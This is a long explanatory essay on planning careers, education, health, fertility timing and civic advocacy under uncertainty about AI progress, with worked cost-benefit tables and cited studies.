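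Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a recent 16 percent relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs, using American employers' records. They found similar declines of 15 and 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before ChatGPT. Using household survey data, they estimate the recent decline at 12 percent by one method and 2 percent by another. In both recessions, however, older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground, which they have not clearly done this time.

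Office jobs exposed to AI have therefore probably become harder to enter, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. School-leavers face the same shortage of openings either way. The cause matters more for how long the shortage will last, since hiring usually recovers after a slump but may not after a change in technology.

Findings on pay also differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but slower real wage growth where people use AI most, especially among low earners. Base salaries leave out tips, overtime and bonuses, which could partly explain why the findings differ.

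In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion (described in SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Three percent is fewer than 40 people, and the poll could not count jobs that AI led employers not to advertise.

### Todd's three scenarios

Someone choosing a course has to think well beyond the current job market. Benjamin Todd set out three scenarios in his May interview with 80,000 Hours.

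In the fast scenario, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, each improvement speeds up the next, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. Todd said that some forecasters with very good records gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be automated during 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2028. In the middle scenario, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slow scenario, current methods stop improving, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

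The slow scenario could still be hard on workers. The labour economist Guy Berger expects AI to cause many sudden and unpleasant changes in particular jobs over years or decades, but not lasting mass unemployment (Berger, 2026, *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*).

Todd doesn't think most people should plan for "three years or nothing". He argues, as described earlier, that young people can do far more good after some years of training. A more selfish reason is that a choice between law and accounting, for example, affects income most if AI is slow to take over computer-based work.

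### What each choice costs and when it pays

The costs in the table are illustrative, with time valued at £15 an hour.

| Choice | Cost | Payback | Reversible? | When it is most regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to use AI well in the present job | £1,000 a year for a subscription and an hour's practice a week | Within a year if it saves 90 minutes a week | Yes | Fast scenario, but only slightly |
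| Short course | £1,200, including time | Two years | Only the fee and time are lost | Any scenario in which the skill dates within a year |
| Three-year degree | £75,000, including missed pay | 7.5 years after graduating | Partly | Fast scenario |
| Move to work that needs physical presence or trust | £6,000 for training, plus any fall in pay | Soon if the old job disappears, perhaps 17 years if it declines slowly | Harder each year | Slow scenario |
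| Keep up professional contacts | £150 a year in time | One shorter job search | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Leave education early | The higher pay a qualification would have brought | Immediate, through wages | Sometimes | Slow scenario |

The degree is the largest of these bets. Suppose an 18-year-old starts in autumn 2027, pays £30,000 in fees and gives up £45,000 in wages. After she graduates in 2030, the degree raises her pay from £25,000 to £35,000 a year until AI removes the advantage in 2030, 2035 or 2060, depending on the scenario. The next table shows her gain or loss before tax and interest. It also includes a student with one year left, and a short course that adds £800 to pay in its first year and half as much in each year after that.

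| | Fast, to 2030 | Middle, to 2035 | Slow, to 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year degree | −£75,000 | −£25,000 | +£225,000 |
| Last year of a degree | −£5,000 | +£45,000 | +£295,000 |
| Short course | +£200 | +£400 | +£400 |

If the fast and middle scenarios are equally likely, the full degree breaks even if the slow scenario has about an 18 percent chance. If the degree raises pay by only £5,000 a year, the break-even chance rises to 45 percent, so the choice of subject and college matters a great deal. England's student loans reduce the risk, because graduates repay 9 percent of their income above roughly £25,000 and the government cancels whatever remains after 40 years. A graduate whose wages collapsed in 2030 would repay nothing while her income stayed below the threshold. With a loan for the fees, the break-even chance falls from 18 to about 9 percent.

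Dropping out with a year to go is a much worse bet than never starting. The student has already spent most of the money. Dropping out saves her £5,000 in the fast scenario but loses her £295,000 in the slow one. If she has a good job offer, she could ask the university for a year's leave, which would let her go back if the job went badly or the forecast proved wrong.

People who skip university can still end up in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as receptionist, bank teller or filing clerk, which often need no degree. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers up to the age of 30 were falling behind, which suggests that experience protects workers less in these occupations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that American graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, although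 their advantage is shrinking.

A 17-year-old, who has no invoices or staff list to watch for warning signs, could check the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* before accepting a place on a course. It tracks American employment by age and exposure to AI. If employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen further behind, she might choose a course with a work placement. The dashboard is only a weak guide to any one career, especially outside the United States.

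### How quickly AI skills date

Advice to "learn AI skills" often amounts to taking a course on one product or learning tips for writing prompts. The forum essay *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* says that learning to prompt is shallow and that mastery of a particular tool does not last. AI systems solved 4.4 percent of one set of software problems in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. A programmer who had learned in 2023 to work around their mistakes would have had much less use for that skill a year later.

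If a skill adds G pounds to pay in its first year and loses a fixed share d of its remaining value each year, its total value is

G / d

The short course in the table adds £800 in the first year, and this benefit halves each year, so the course is worth £1,600 in total and justifies its £1,200 cost. If the benefit fell by 80 percent each year instead, the course would be worth only £1,000.

The ability to judge when to trust AI's answers should stay useful longer, because it depends on knowing the subject. The essay recommends using a leading model heavily on one's own work, while continuing to do some of the hardest tasks without it. People are poor judges of whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better,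 so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but workers still need to measure the benefit. They could toss a coin before each of twenty similar tasks to decide whether to use AI, then record how long each took and any errors.

The essay also warns about losing skills. In one study, after Polish endoscopists got used to working with AI, they found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The risk is greater for trainees, who may never develop the judgement.

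If everyone learns to use AI, nobody has an advantage over colleagues, but anyone who refuses may fall behind. Whether the faster workers keep their jobs depends on their customers. If AI makes a share a of a job k times as fast, output per worker is multiplied by

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

Todd told Qureshi that American radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI made that work twice as fast, each radiologist could handle 20 percent more patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 20 percent. In fact, the number of radiologists has risen.

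Todd's other example is less reassuring in the long run. Cash machines halved the number of staff each American bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for about 20 years. Teller jobs declined only once customers could bank by phone. Todd therefore recommends work that people would buy much more of if it were cheaper, such as healthcare. Demand for tax returns, by contrast, would grow little if the price fell.

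### What happens if everyone chooses a trade

Plumbers and electricians need to be in the customer's house, so AI will probably take longer to replace them than to replace people who work at a screen. Todd still thinks it makes little sense for a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because consultants earn so much more now. He sees a stronger case for learning a trade if someone was already undecided between that and college.

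Suppose a consultant earns £45,000 and her pay falls by 2 percent a year, while a plumber earns £35,000 and his pay rises by 1 percent a year. His salary overtakes hers after about eight years, but his total earnings take about 17 years to catch up. If her job disappeared in 2030, he would be ahead far sooner. Choosing plumbing is partly insurance against fast progress in AI, and it costs her income if progress is slow. Robots may eventually do the plumbing too, which is why Todd talks of "riding the wave" of whatever is valuable at the time instead of looking for one permanently safe job.

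The advice also becomes less useful as more people follow it. In a country with 250,000 electricians and 3 million administrative workers, the number of electricians would rise by almost a quarter if just 1 in 50 of the administrative workers retrained. Pay would probably fall unless demand grew too, and office workers who had lost their jobs would have less money to spend on electrical work. The economist Richard Freeman described a similar cycle among American engineers in the 1970s. High salaries attracted students, who graduated several years later into a crowded market.

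Apprenticeships and licensing rules protect people who are already qualified, but make it slower and harder for others to qualify once the need for more workers is obvious. A shortage of master electricians doesn't guarantee openings for beginners, so anyone considering a trade should ask local employers how many trainees they will take next year and what newly qualified workers earn.

Jobs that depend on trust may suit some office workers better, because they can keep using what they already know. A translator could move into court or hospital interpreting, where people may want a person in the room who can take responsibility for mistakes. Todd suggests that white-collar workers look first for roles in their own field that involve management, social skills or messy practical problems. He also expects demand for caregiving and other work where human contact is part of the service. But care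 work is already poorly paid in many countries, and people who prefer a human carer may not be willing or able to pay her well.

Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* mentions Todd's ABZ method for planning under deep uncertainty. Plan A is the preferred path, plan B covers nearby alternatives, and plan Z is a fallback if everything goes wrong. For the translator, plan A might be interpreting and plan B the electrical course. Plan Z could be working shifts at her brother's shop and living in his spare room. She should ask him now whether he would agree to that.

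### Professional contacts in a slow job market

Contacts become more valuable when jobs are hard to find. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) describes an AI arms race in hiring. Applicants can use AI to produce polished applications in minutes, and employers can use it to sort through them. A former colleague who can vouch for someone's work gives an employer information that a well-written letter no longer provides.

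Moderately weak connections led to more job moves than strong ones in experiments on about 20 million LinkedIn users, published in 2022. This may be because close friends tend to hear about the same vacancies. Former colleagues at other companies are therefore worth messaging or meeting for coffee a few times a year.

Spending ten hours a year keeping in touch with former colleagues costs £150 if each hour is valued at £15. If a contact would shorten a job search by one month and the worker takes home £2,000 a month, the effort breaks even when the chance of needing it is 7.5 percent a year. Many people would enjoy the meetings anyway, which lowers that figure. The contact has to be kept up before the job ends, since a former colleague who has heard nothing for ten years may not remember the worker well enough to recommend them.

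## Health, relationships and having children

Savings and training help only people who live long enough to use them. John-Clark Levin, who favours spending more now, also thinks that AI makes it more important to avoid an early death. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, he points out that a 35-year-old who rides a motorcycle is risking about 45 years of life at ordinary life expectancy, but could be risking several times as many if AI leads to medicine that greatly extends healthy life.

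### How much longer lives would change the sum

In 2022, about 26 American motorcyclists died per 100 million miles travelled, compared with about 1 person in a car. Someone who rides 3,000 miles a year instead of driving therefore raises their yearly chance of dying by roughly 75 in 100,000. The table multiplies that added risk by the years a 35-year-old could expect to lose, under hypothetical beliefs about the future.

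| Belief | Expected years left | Expected loss from a year's riding |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lifespan | 45 | 12 days |
| A 20% chance of living another 150 years, otherwise ordinary | 66 | 18 days |
| A 50% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years, otherwise ordinary | 25 | 7 days |
| A 50% chance of that catastrophe and a 20% chance of another 150 years | 46 | 13 days |

In the last row, the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about AI almost cancel out. Even the pessimist in the third row loses a week of life for each year of riding. Levin's premise makes safety more valuable, but safety is worthwhile without it. The risk to careful riders is lower than these figures, because the death rate includes drunk and unlicensed riders. Someone who loves riding may reasonably accept the risk, and Levin doesn't tell them to stop.

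There is no sign yet in death rates that AI is extending life. American life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), but fewer overdose deaths can raise the average without anyone ageing more slowly. In England and Wales, the age-adjusted death rate in 2025 was the lowest since at least 1994, according to ONS's *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (2026).

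### The main causes of early death

Levin notes that accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58 percent of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. He therefore advises young people to avoid hard drugs, binge drinking, violent partners and driving while drunk, tired or distracted, and to look after their mental health.

Older people face different dangers than younger people do. According to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), about 1 in 900 Americans aged 25 to 34 died in 2025, compared with 1 in 119 aged 55 to 64. Across all ages, heart disease killed 694,708 people, cancer 622,832 and accidents 184,265.

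ONS, Britain's national statistics office, counts a death as avoidable if the person was under 75 and prevention or good treatment can generally avert deaths from that cause. In England, 21.3 percent of deaths in 2024 met that definition, and about 64 percent of those were preventable before the person fell ill. Men in the poorest tenth of areas died of avoidable causes at 3.7 times the rate of men in the richest tenth, so personal habits clearly don't explain all avoidable deaths.

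Smoking is the health habit with the best-measured effects. *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality* (Cho, Brill and colleagues, 2024) followed 1.48 million adults in four countries. Smokers died at almost three times the rate of people who had never smoked, and lost 12 to 13 years of life between the ages of 40 and 79.

Levin still advises against smoking, but he thinks it is probably less deadly for today's young people than such figures imply, because better treatments may arrive before they fall ill. Even so, much of the benefit of quitting comes quickly. Among women in their fifties who had quit within the past three years, the extra risk of death was 63 percent lower than among women who still smoked, and for men it was 54 percent lower.

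Suppose a 50-year-old woman who has never smoked has a 250 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and a woman of the same age who smokes has a 700 in 100,000 chance. If quitting removed 63 percent of the difference, the smoker's annual risk of death would fall by about 280 in 100,000. At the $90 per 1 in 100,000 used earlier, that reduction is worth about $25,000 a year, and she would also save the price of the cigarettes. Quitting would be worthwhile even if she expected the world to end in ten years.

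This evidence is observational. People who quit may also look after themselves better in other ways, although Cho and colleagues adjusted for education, alcohol and obesity. Some people quit because they are already ill, which would make quitting look less useful than it is.

In a German study, *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death*, men who quit smoking before 30 and women who quit before 40 had no significantly higher risk of dying from causes other than lung cancer than people who had never smoked. But quitting is hard, so a 25-year-old who plans to smoke for another decade and then stop may not manage it. A 2023 Cochrane review estimated that about 6 in 100 people who try to quit without medication or other aids succeed for six months or more, compared with about 14 in 100 who use varenicline, cytisine or e-cigarettes.

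The evidence for treating high blood pressure is stronger, because researchers have tested treatment in randomised trials. A 2016 review of 123 trials found that each 10-point reduction in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, cut deaths from all causes by 13 percent. A home monitor costs about £25, and many pharmacies in England offer free checks to people over 40. Quitting smoking and treating high blood pressure are both no-regret actions for most people who need them.

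### Friends, neighbours and elderly relatives

People with close relationships tend to live longer. A 2010 review by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies of more than 300,000 people in total and found that those with stronger social ties had 50 percent higher odds of surviving over an average of seven and a half years. However, illness can cause isolation as well as result from it. In an American trial published in 2003, 2,481 heart attack patients received either usual care or counselling for depression and loneliness. The counselling slightly improved their mood and social support but didn't reduce deaths or further heart attacks. It may have come too late or done too little, but the trial is a reason not to assume that making friends would raise a person's odds of survival by 50 percent.

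Studies of disasters have similar limits. After the Chicago heatwave of July 1995, researchers compared 339 people who had died with neighbours of similar age who had survived. People who lived alone had roughly twice the odds of dying. A visiting friend can notice that someone is confused from the heat, but people who live alone may also be poorer or frailer. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich found that neighbourhoods with stronger community ties recovered faster after disasters in Japan, India and the United States, but they may also have had better local government or other advantages that are hard to measure.

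Friendship is worth the time even without a proven effect on survival. A three-hour evening with neighbours each month takes time worth £540 a year at £15 an hour, but most people who enjoy the company wouldn't count that as a loss. Exchanging phone numbers and spare keys takes a few minutes and could help in any long power cut. Turning down a much better job to stay near friends is a larger sacrifice and needs to be weighed separately.

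Levin also recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, because people now in their eighties and nineties may not live to benefit from longevity medicine. This is good advice even if the medicine never arrives. About 1 in 8 Americans aged 85 or over died in 2025, so someone who waits a year to see a grandmother of that age has roughly a 1 in 8 chance of being too late.

### Waiting for better fertility medicine

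Levin's advice about children is much riskier. He tells people not to rush into having them, because he expects that in the 2030s women will have children in their forties about as routinely as they do in their thirties today. He worries that fear of infertility pushes women to settle for the wrong partner.

Current fertility treatment can't make up for many years of delay. *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), from Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, reports that 38 percent of embryos transferred during IVF in 2024 led to a birth for patients aged 18 to 34, compared with 8 percent for patients aged 43 to 44. These rates exclude women who produced no embryo to transfer. The average for all ages rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 30 percent in 2024. If the rate for the older group also grew by half every decade, it would take nearly 40 years to reach 38 percent.

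*Realizing a desired family size* (Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 couples to find the latest age at which a woman should start trying for the number of children she wants, with and without IVF.

| Chance of success | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 (32) | 31 (27) | 28 (23) |
| 75% | 39 (37) | 35 (34) | 33 (31) |
| 50% | 42 (41) | 39 (38) | 36 (35) |

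The simulation used Dutch IVF results from 2013. When Habbema and colleagues raised the success rate of each IVF cycle by a quarter, the latest ages changed by at most two years.

Consider a 31-year-old who wants two children and would use IVF. She has a 90 percent chance if she starts now and a 50 percent chance if she waits until 39. Let b be the chance that by then an affordable new treatment restores the 90 percent. If she waits, her chance of having two children is

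50% + 40% × b

To keep an 80 percent chance, she would need b to be 75 percent. In a comment under his essay, Levin puts the chance of AGI at more than 50 percent before 2030 and more than 80 percent before 2037. AGI would have to arrive first, and the treatment would then have to pass trials and reach clinics by about 2034. Faster research could shorten some of this, but doctors would still have to wait for the resulting children to grow up to learn whether they stay healthy.

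The most relevant breakthrough would be making new eggs from a woman's other cells. Scientists did this in mice in 2016, and the mice born from those eggs had healthy young of their own. In 2025, a team made human eggs from skin cells, but Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led the mouse work, called their method too inefficient and risky for immediate use in patients (Science News, *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*). In June 2026, the company Conception announced that it had made the first early human egg cells from stem cells, though it had not yet grown them to maturity (Conception, *The first early human eggs from stem cells*, 2026). Companies may sell such treatments before the science is ready. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) describes similar safety problems with laboratory-made sperm.

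Donor eggs already help many women give birth in their mid-forties, though the child is not genetically theirs. Habbema and colleagues note that an average 40-year-old woman still has a better than even chance of conceiving and having a baby without treatment.

### Egg freezing as a partial hedge

A woman who isn't ready for children can freeze some of her eggs, an option the simulation leaves out, as *Notes on Habbema et al. (2015)* points out. In *The effects of age, mature oocyte number, and cycle number*, Cascante, Grifo and colleagues (2024) followed 731 patients at a New York clinic who had thawed their eggs and either had a baby, were more than 12 weeks pregnant or had used up their eggs and viable embryos.

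| Age when first freezing eggs | Share with a birth or continuing pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Under 38 | 53% |
| 38 to 40 | 36% |
| 41 or over | 21% |

Among women who froze eggs before 38 and thawed at least 20 mature ones, the share was 76 percent. But most patients get far fewer than 20 eggs per round of treatment. *Are women cryopreserving enough oocytes for fertility preservation* found an average of about nine per round, so many women would need to pay for two or three rounds. In Britain, freezing, storage and later thawing typically cost £7,000 to £8,000 for one round, and the NHS doesn't fund it without a medical reason.

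Earlier forecasts of success with frozen eggs were too hopeful. In one model, a 34-year-old with 12 frozen eggs had a 75 percent chance of having a baby, while Cascante and colleagues estimate 52 percent. Clinics' own figures also need careful reading. *Freezing first* (Klein, Conway and colleagues, 2025) reports a 70 percent success rate, but only 144 of its 271 attempts to use frozen eggs had reached an embryo transfer, so that rate can't cover all 271. In 60 of the others, the embryos were still in storage.

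Only about 10 percent of Klein and colleagues' patients had returned to use their frozen eggs after at least four years. Some of the rest may have conceived naturally or decided against children, and others may still return. The British regulator, the HFEA, warns in *Egg freezing* that people shouldn't think of egg freezing as an insurance policy. It can be a sensible purchase for a woman in her early thirties who can afford it, but it doesn't justify planning to start having children at 42.

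### Who bears the regret if progress is slow

If Levin is right, a woman who had children early may have given up some freedom or, more seriously, chosen the wrong partner. If he is wrong, a woman who waited may never have the children she wanted. That risk is greater for her than for a man who also waited, because a woman's age affects a couple's fertility far more than a man's does, unless he is much older, and because he might still have children with a younger partner.

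One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum agrees with much of Levin's list but disagrees most with this item. They think having children is probably good despite the risks from AI, though they want to think more about it before having any.

Some people reach the opposite conclusion from Levin because their forecast is darker. In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at two thirds argues that it could prevent them from raising a child to 18. Another commenter puts the chance of a family dying this way within 20 years at far below 1 percent. Both base their view on the forecast, but many parents would think even a short life is worth having. Julia Wise's *Raising children on the eve of AI* quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be doing ordinary things such as bathing the children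 when it arrived.

Couples who want children can avoid relying on either forecast. They can decide how many they want and what chance of success they would accept, then use the table to find the latest age at which to start. A woman without a partner may reasonably accept a lower chance, or consider donor sperm, since "Don't marry the wrong person" is still good advice. If HFEA's yearly figures ever show 43-year-olds doing as well as 33-year-olds do now, younger women can revise their plans.

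By the same reasoning, advice is not low-regret if it tells people to let a known biological or legal deadline pass because they expect a breakthrough. People can test such advice by asking what they would lose, and whether they could get it back, if the breakthrough came twenty years late.

Levin tells patients to interpret a doctor's "never" as "not for 5–20 years", and often to prioritise survival over risky attempts at a cure. Hope does a paralysed patient little harm, and a patient who refuses a dangerous operation can still choose it later if surgeons could perform it then. But a stroke patient who skips rehabilitation to wait for a cure may miss the early months, when most recovery happens.

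Legal deadlines can come before biological ones. France allows women to freeze eggs without a medical reason only from their 29th birthday until their 37th, so a woman there who waits for better technology may lose the option while her eggs are still usable. Waiting is much safer when the deadline is far away. According to Habbema and colleagues, a 24-year-old who wants one child can wait until 32 and still have a 90 percent chance of having one without IVF.

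## Helping to reduce the risk itself

None of the precautions so far would help in a catastrophe that nobody can survive. A person can only help to make such a catastrophe less likely. This differs from buying a torch because everyone shares the benefit, including people who did nothing, and because one person's effort will almost certainly change nothing.

### A small chance of changing a large outcome

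Suppose a law would lower each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by r. The expected benefit of one letter in favour of it is

p × r × N × v

where p is the chance that the letter decides whether the law passes, N is the number of people the law protects, and v is the value of saving one life. The argument for writing is that N can be large enough to make up for a tiny p.

*Writing Your Representatives*, an EA Forum post, estimates that changing the result of one vote in the U.S. Congress takes about 2.2 million messages and $58 million of volunteers' time, or $26 a message. That is 17 cents for each of 340 million Americans. American agencies value a life at $9 million, and at that rate 17 cents is a fair price for lowering one person's risk of death by 1 in 53 million. If the law would lower every American's risk by more than that, the messages are worth sending for the country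 as a whole.

These messages are not worth writing for a family that cares only about itself. One message has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of deciding the vote. Even if the law would save all four members from certain death, making it worth $36 million to them, the message would be worth only about $16 to them, less than the $26 it costs. The family would do better to let other people write, but those people can reason the same way. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

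Even a little concern for strangers can make the message worth sending. Someone who values a stranger's life at a thousandth of their own should send it if the law would lower everyone's risk by more than about 1 in 53,000. Campaigns can also give people private reasons to take part, such as company or fun. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then recruit others. Ideas for the group include recruitment leaderboards and ringing bells across a city at eight every night.

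The figure of 2.2 million messages is very rough. The model's range runs from 810,000 to 17 million, and the post scales up its estimate for Congress from a state legislature. The estimate also covers only the final vote, which most bills in Congress never reach. Still, 1 in 2.2 million is a far higher probability than the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's dialogue. A more serious problem is that the $58 million leaves out any costs of the law itself, and a bad law could be worse than no law.

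### What the actions cost

In November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours published *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, which lists seven ways to help. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet treat it as one of the most important issues. Politicians fear public opinion, and especially being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. The list begins with talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues, then posting on social media, then writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. Wiblin suggests picking one action and starting that week. *What you can do about AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also recommends donating and, for those who can, working in the field.

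| Action | Rough cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to people one knows | Minutes | Good for getting friends to vote, thin for changing their minds |
| Post on social media | Minutes | Very little |
| Sign a form letter | Two minutes | Congressional staff say it has some influence |
| Write a letter or ring | Half an hour | Two experiments in state legislatures |
| Visit a representative | Half a day | Congressional staff rank it highest |
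| Give money | Any sum, and up to an hour to choose a fund | No direct measurements |
| Volunteer for a campaign | A few hours a week | Mostly anecdotes |
| Change jobs | Months of applications, perhaps lower pay | Depends on the person and the job |

Wiblin says somebody is running large numbers of fake social media accounts that oppose regulation, and that journalists and officials may mistake their posts for public opinion. He argues that ordinary people could correct this impression by posting their real views. But a politician can't easily tell which posts come from real people, let alone from voters in the right district, a problem that a letter with an address on it avoids.

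### How legislators respond to letters and calls

The best evidence comes from two experiments that Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran with campaign groups. The first, published in 2009, concerned smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a group that supporters would email or a group they would leave alone. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that an average of three emails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. The effect is large for so few emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

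*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the second experiment, which took place in Michigan in 2011. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of an anti-bullying bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected anyone who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Bergan and Rick Cole had randomly assigned the 148 legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. Those assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls worked no better than 22. If that pattern holds generally, a letter does the most good on a subject the legislator has heard little about.

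Both experiments were small, so the true effects could be much weaker. Bergan also warns that bullying was an obscure issue on which the parties had not taken clear sides, and expects calls to matter less on well-known, divisive issues. By the autumn of 2026, AI risk was widely covered in the news. A technical AI bill in a state legislature may still resemble the Michigan case, but a national ban on superintelligence does not. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. They typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and may get 3,000 now.

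Expert advocates have had less success than constituents in influencing legislators. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states and found that lobbying had no effect on whether legislators publicly backed a policy. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans, but this made no measurable difference to their support. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, support rose by about 4 percentage points. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, although calls from constituents may have had some.

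Letters from constituents about AI probably influence legislators by showing them what voters think, rather than by informing them about AI. Butler and Nickerson's *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* provides some support for this. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Letters are a poorer guide to opinion than a survey, because the people who write them aren't typical, but most legislators have no survey of their district's views on AI.

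Congressional staff gave similar answers when the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit, asked what influences their bosses. They ranked visits from constituents first, followed by personal letters, emails and calls, then lobbyists, and form letters last. Staff may not want to admit that lobbyists count for more than voters, so it is easier to believe that personal messages matter more than form letters than that they matter more than lobbyists. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, a study of letters and lobbying on climate bills in California, also suggests that groups with little money can have an effect. But the letters weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the bills might explain the result.

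A friendly reply does not show that a letter worked. Magee describes an experiment in which researchers sent each of the 100 US senators one letter in favour of immigration and one against. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when answering the favourable letter. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's advice, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI says a representative's office credited their repeated calls and emails with making it more aware of AI risk. That may well be true, but the experiment is a reason for caution, because such offices also have good reason to be polite.

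All of this evidence is American. British MPs usually vote as their party tells them to, so a letter may achieve more by prompting an MP to question a minister than by changing a vote.

### Talking to people one knows

Wiblin puts conversation first because people judge which opinions are sensible partly by listening to those they trust. A listener might also take a job in the field and do far more than the person who raised the subject.

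Friends and relatives affect whether people vote. In an experiment published in 2008, Nickerson sent canvassers to homes with two voters, where they urged whoever answered the door either to vote or to recycle. About 60 percent of the effect on voting passed to the other voter. Aaron Schein and colleagues studied an app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 American elections, and estimated that the texts raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 15.

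Changing someone's mind is harder than reminding them to vote. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Opinions about AI may be easier to shift, since few people have held one for long. Kalla and Broockman had earlier found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In those conversations, canvassers asked people about their own experiences. The canvassers were strangers, though, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of friends discussing AI.

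The experiments that Magee reviews offer some hints about what to say. Hahrie Han had assistants ask 166 pedestrians to give to an environmental group. When the assistants added a few sentences about a lake where they had swum as children, 68 percent gave, compared with 49 percent of those who heard only the facts. Han later emailed members of a health reform group asking them to sign a pledge. Of those who got a standard message, 3.7 percent signed, compared with 11 percent of those whose message quoted their own earlier words.

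Frightening people may backfire. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of a climate group. Messages about threats to the reader's health or food made people more worried about climate change but cut the number who signed a petition by 13 and 15 percent. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, someone who wants her brother to write to his MP might do better to explain what changed her own mind, ask what he thinks and suggest one thing to do, instead of describing how AI might kill everyone.

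### Giving money or changing jobs

For anyone with up to $1,000 to give and less than an hour to choose, *Donation guide* suggests a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose staff pick the projects, or a donor lottery. If 100 people each put $100 into a lottery, one person drawn at random decides where the $10,000 goes. Each person still directs $100 on average, but only the winner has to spend weeks comparing charities.

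A common objection to donating is that a few very rich donors already pay for most work on AI safety, so they may give less to any group that raises money elsewhere. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* replies that small donors can support work that large funders are too slow to assess, or that would suffer from depending on them. For instance, a group that criticises AI companies may be more credible if it isn't funded by those companies' shareholders. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that many large funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so their giving could shrink if AI companies' valuations collapsed. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less urgent in that case.

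In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that campaign groups are very short of money compared with the rest of the field. Gates used to run one, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions for the post, so the claims are worth checking before donating.

Money given to AI groups can't go to other charities. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 spent on bednets saves one life for certain, so $1 billion would save 500,000. To save as many lives in expectation, counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, $1 billion in AI donations would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. That is a modest target if the risk is around 10 percent. But nobody can measure a change that small, whereas researchers have tested bednets in many trials.

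Political donations have a more definite benefit, which is access to policymakers. Kalla and Broockman worked with a group seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group described attendees as local donors instead of local constituents, senior policymakers took part three to four times as often.

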